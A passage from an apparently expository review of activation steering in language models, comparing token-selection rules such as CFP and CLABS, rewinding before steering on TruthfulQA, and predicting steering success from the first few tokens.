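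The two rules also did less damage to the text. The next table shows what happened when the researchers pushed Gemma away from toxicity while it followed ordinary instructions, with a budget of half the tokens. Perplexity measures how surprising the text is to a language model, and a large rise suggests less fluent writing. The last two columns show how often each judge preferred the steered response to the unsteered one:

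| Tokens steered | Perplexity | GPT-5-mini | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.0 | – | – |
| Random | 30.2 | 50.1% | 52.3% |
| High entropy | 28.1 | 54.0% | 54.0% |
| CFP | 24.5 | 57.1% | 56.4% |
| CLABS | 23.9 | 56.2% | 55.6% |
| All | 41.2 | 43.2% | 44.9% |

An unhelpful target still made responses worse, even when the tokens were chosen well. When the researchers made Gemma sound fearful at the same budget, the judges preferred the CLABS responses only 44.6% and 46.2% of the time.

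#### Why the drift rules did better

Steering a token that is already on target often has little effect, and a correction used in the experiments makes this more likely. After each push away from toxicity, the correction stops the state's component along the toxic direction from falling below zero, so a push can remove little when that component is already near zero. Unlike the random rule, CFP and CLABS avoid these tokens.

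The entropy rules were also handicapped by having to use the previous step's entropy, which made them push just after the uncertain choice instead of just before it. In the experiments on verb tense by Klerings and colleagues, a push one token too late had no effect. Hu and colleagues reweight the next token's probabilities at the end of the pass, so their gate acts on the uncertain choice itself. The poor results in *Right Token, Right Time* are therefore weak evidence against using entropy to guide methods that can act at the right step.

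CLABS's memory gave a smaller benefit than its use of the current alignment. In a test on Gemma with half the tokens steered, random pushes reduced toxicity by 0.12. A version of CLABS without memory reduced it by 0.21, and the full rule by 0.24, with a standard deviation of about 0.02 across three runs. (Random pushes at half the tokens had cut toxicity by 0.237 in *A Coin Flip Per Token*, but with different prompts and longer responses, so the absolute figures aren't comparable.)

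The paper also proves that CLABS is stable under a simple model of steering:

ŝₜ₊₁ = φŝₜ + (1 − φ)b + gmₜ + noise

Alignment carries over from one token to the next by a factor φ. Its average without steering is b, and a push (mₜ = 1) adds g. With the settings above, g ≤ φ is sufficient for stability, because the other requirement is then easily met. In this model, the effect of a push fades steadily. If φ is 0.8, less than half of the effect remains by the fifth token after the push.

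Under this model, every push also adds the same total alignment, except pushes too close to the end to have their full effect. The choice of tokens would then hardly affect the average. The researchers therefore attribute the differences between rules to steering having more effect at some tokens than at others, which the proof does not cover.

The experiments show that steering where the text has drifted beats choosing positions at random or by entropy, but they don't compare it with using the whole budget in one block at the start of the response. In *A Coin Flip Per Token*, an opening block did about as well as scattered pushes at equal budgets. This suggests that CFP and CLABS would beat an opening block on emotion when the budget is small, although the inference combines two different set-ups. A direct test could add an opening block to the comparison and report which positions CFP and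 CLABS choose.

### Going back before steering

A rule that waits for signs of trouble may act only after the model has written something wrong. Cheng, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Steering When Necessary*, deal with this by rewinding the text:

1. After each token, a classifier reads 24 of the model's attention heads and estimates the probability that the answer is going wrong.
2. If the probability exceeds a threshold, the method deletes the last ten tokens.
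3. The model rewrites them with steering, which then continues to the end of the answer. The push is stronger when the estimated probability is higher.

Llama-2-7B-Chat was tested on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The score multiplies the percentage of truthful answers by the percentage of informative ones, so a model can't score well by giving vague answers.

| When the classifier judges | Where steering begins | Score |
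|---|---|---|
| No steering | – | 66.50 |
| After the question | Start of the answer | 72.55 |
| During the answer | Next token, without rewinding | 62.11 |
| During the answer | Ten tokens back | 80.56 |
| During the answer | Start of the answer | 81.60 |
| After the whole answer | Start of the answer | 81.96 |

Deciding whether to steer based on the question alone is too early because the model hasn't yet made a mistake. Given the same question about the capital of the United States, one model may answer correctly and another may say Paris. The classifier's estimates of truthfulness for questions mostly fell between 0.3 and 0.5, so they gave little basis for choosing when to steer. Cheng and colleagues had also trained the classifier on questions followed by answers, so it wasn't well suited to judging a question by itself. Even so, steering based on the question alone beat the unsteered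 model.

Steering as soon as the classifier detected a problem, but without rewinding, scored below the unsteered model. Cheng and colleagues conclude that the steering came too late. Lateness alone would explain a lack of improvement, but the lower score means that steering also did harm. It may have made answers less informative, as the full method did, which raised the share of truthful answers from 66.8% to 93.9% but lowered the share of informative ones from 99.5% to 85.8%. On the multiple-choice version of the test, steering without rewinding scored slightly better than no steering.

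The best time to judge an answer was therefore later than the best time to start steering it. The highest score came from judging the whole answer and then restarting it with steering. Steering every answer from the start at a fixed strength scored lower, at 76.11, so leaving good answers alone also helped. However, starting earlier also meant steering for longer, and Cheng and colleagues didn't test brief steering after rewinding.

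#### What rewinding costs

Rewinding ten tokens makes the model write ten extra tokens, whereas waiting for the complete answer and starting again roughly doubles the work. The ten-token rewind performed only 1.4 points worse than the full restart. In tests of rewinds from 2 to 20 tokens, longer ones generally worked better.

The ten-token rewind and the full restart differed little because the rewind usually went back to the beginning too. At the threshold that gave the score of 80.56, the classifier detected 304 of 407 problems within the first ten tokens. In a long chain of reasoning, the mistake might lie hundreds of tokens before the point of detection, and a ten-token rewind would leave it in place.

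Rewinding also complicates applications that show text as the model writes it. The developer has to hold back the last few tokens or let the user see them disappear. The threshold also affects this delay. At 0.6, most detections came after the twentieth token, and the score fell to 63.29.

### Predicting success from the first few tokens

A developer could check early on whether steering is working, before an answer goes wrong. To test this, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) collected 1.42 million steered responses for *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, using 150 target concepts, 50 prompts, three small chat models and many steering strengths. A language model labelled each response as under-steered if the concept was missing, successful if it was present in a coherent answer, or over-steered if the answer had broken down.

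The average success rate across all steering strengths, including those far too weak or too strong, ranged from 11% to 23% depending on the model and the type of steering vector. Formatting targets, such as writing in capitals, had lower success rates than targets such as a sceptical tone or the persona of a teacher. The best strength varied widely between concepts.

To predict the outcome, Fan and colleagues let the steered model write up to six tokens. They then ran the same tokens through the model without steering and compared the two runs' internal states at several layers, checking, for instance, whether the change still points along the steering direction after passing through later layers. A classifier based on decision trees used these measurements to predict one of the three labels.

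They scored the predictions by macro-F1. For each label, F1 combines precision, the share of its predictions that are right, with recall, the share of actual cases that it finds:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores for the three labels, so a classifier can't score well by always predicting the most common one. On concepts missing from its training data, the classifier scored about 0.7. For the more predictable type of vector, a classifier using only the strength and the vector's length scored 0.52 to 0.64, so the model's early states added useful information.

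The classifier recognised over-steering best, finding 87% to 93% of cases. It mistook 20% to 37% of successful responses for under-steered ones. A developer who abandoned every run predicted to be under-steered would therefore discard many that would have succeeded.

With the same type of vector, the first two tokens accounted for over 75% of the importance that the classifier gave to its measurements. But the researchers measured only tokens 1, 2, 4 and 6, so the first two would have accounted for half if all positions had mattered equally. The results show that success is partly predictable from the opening. They don't show that the opening determines success or that later steering is unnecessary, because the researchers steered every response from start to finish.

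The prediction is still useful for choosing a strength. Fan and colleagues generated a few tokens at each strength, ranked the strengths by their predicted chance of success, and completed the responses in that order, stopping after one succeeded or after 20 attempts. This search succeeded about 98% as often as completing a response at every strength, and it generated about 11% as many tokens.

### Matching the placement to the target

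The best place to intervene depends on which later tokens the intervention is meant to change. A refusal affects the whole response but usually depends on its opening, while the tense of a sentence may depend on one verb. A mood can fade as the text continues, so the intervention may need to be repeated. The answer to a maths problem can depend on a choice partway through the reasoning. Intervening after the commitment boundary is more useful for saving tokens than for changing the answer.

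The developer can combine these placements with a check of the first few tokens, or with rewinding if a problem becomes visible only later. In every case, the response needs enough room after the intervention for the change to take effect. The ratings below are judgements about the evidence for each placement:

| Target | Where to intervene | Main evidence | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
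| Whole-response mode, such as refusing or reasoning before answering | The prompt-final token and the first few generated tokens | Brief early pushes worked for Zhu and Zhu and for He and colleagues; early steering was competitive on harmful requests for Hu and colleagues | Moderate: several models, but no fair test of an equally short late push |
| Local wording, such as the tense of a verb | The token just before the word | Klerings and colleagues changed the tense at this position but not one token earlier or later | Weak: a few short examples |
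| Sustained style, such as a fearful tone | Tokens where the text has drifted from the target | CFP and CLABS beat random and entropy-based choice in *Right Token, Right Time*; a longer block added more fear for Eshraghi and colleagues | Moderate: consistent on two base models, but without an opening block at the same budget |
| Reasoned answer, such as the solution to a maths problem | Uncertain choices of method or next step, before the answer is settled | Substituting better tokens at uncertain points raised accuracy for Akgül and colleagues; resampling often found forks partway through | Moderate for replacing tokens, weak for activation steering |
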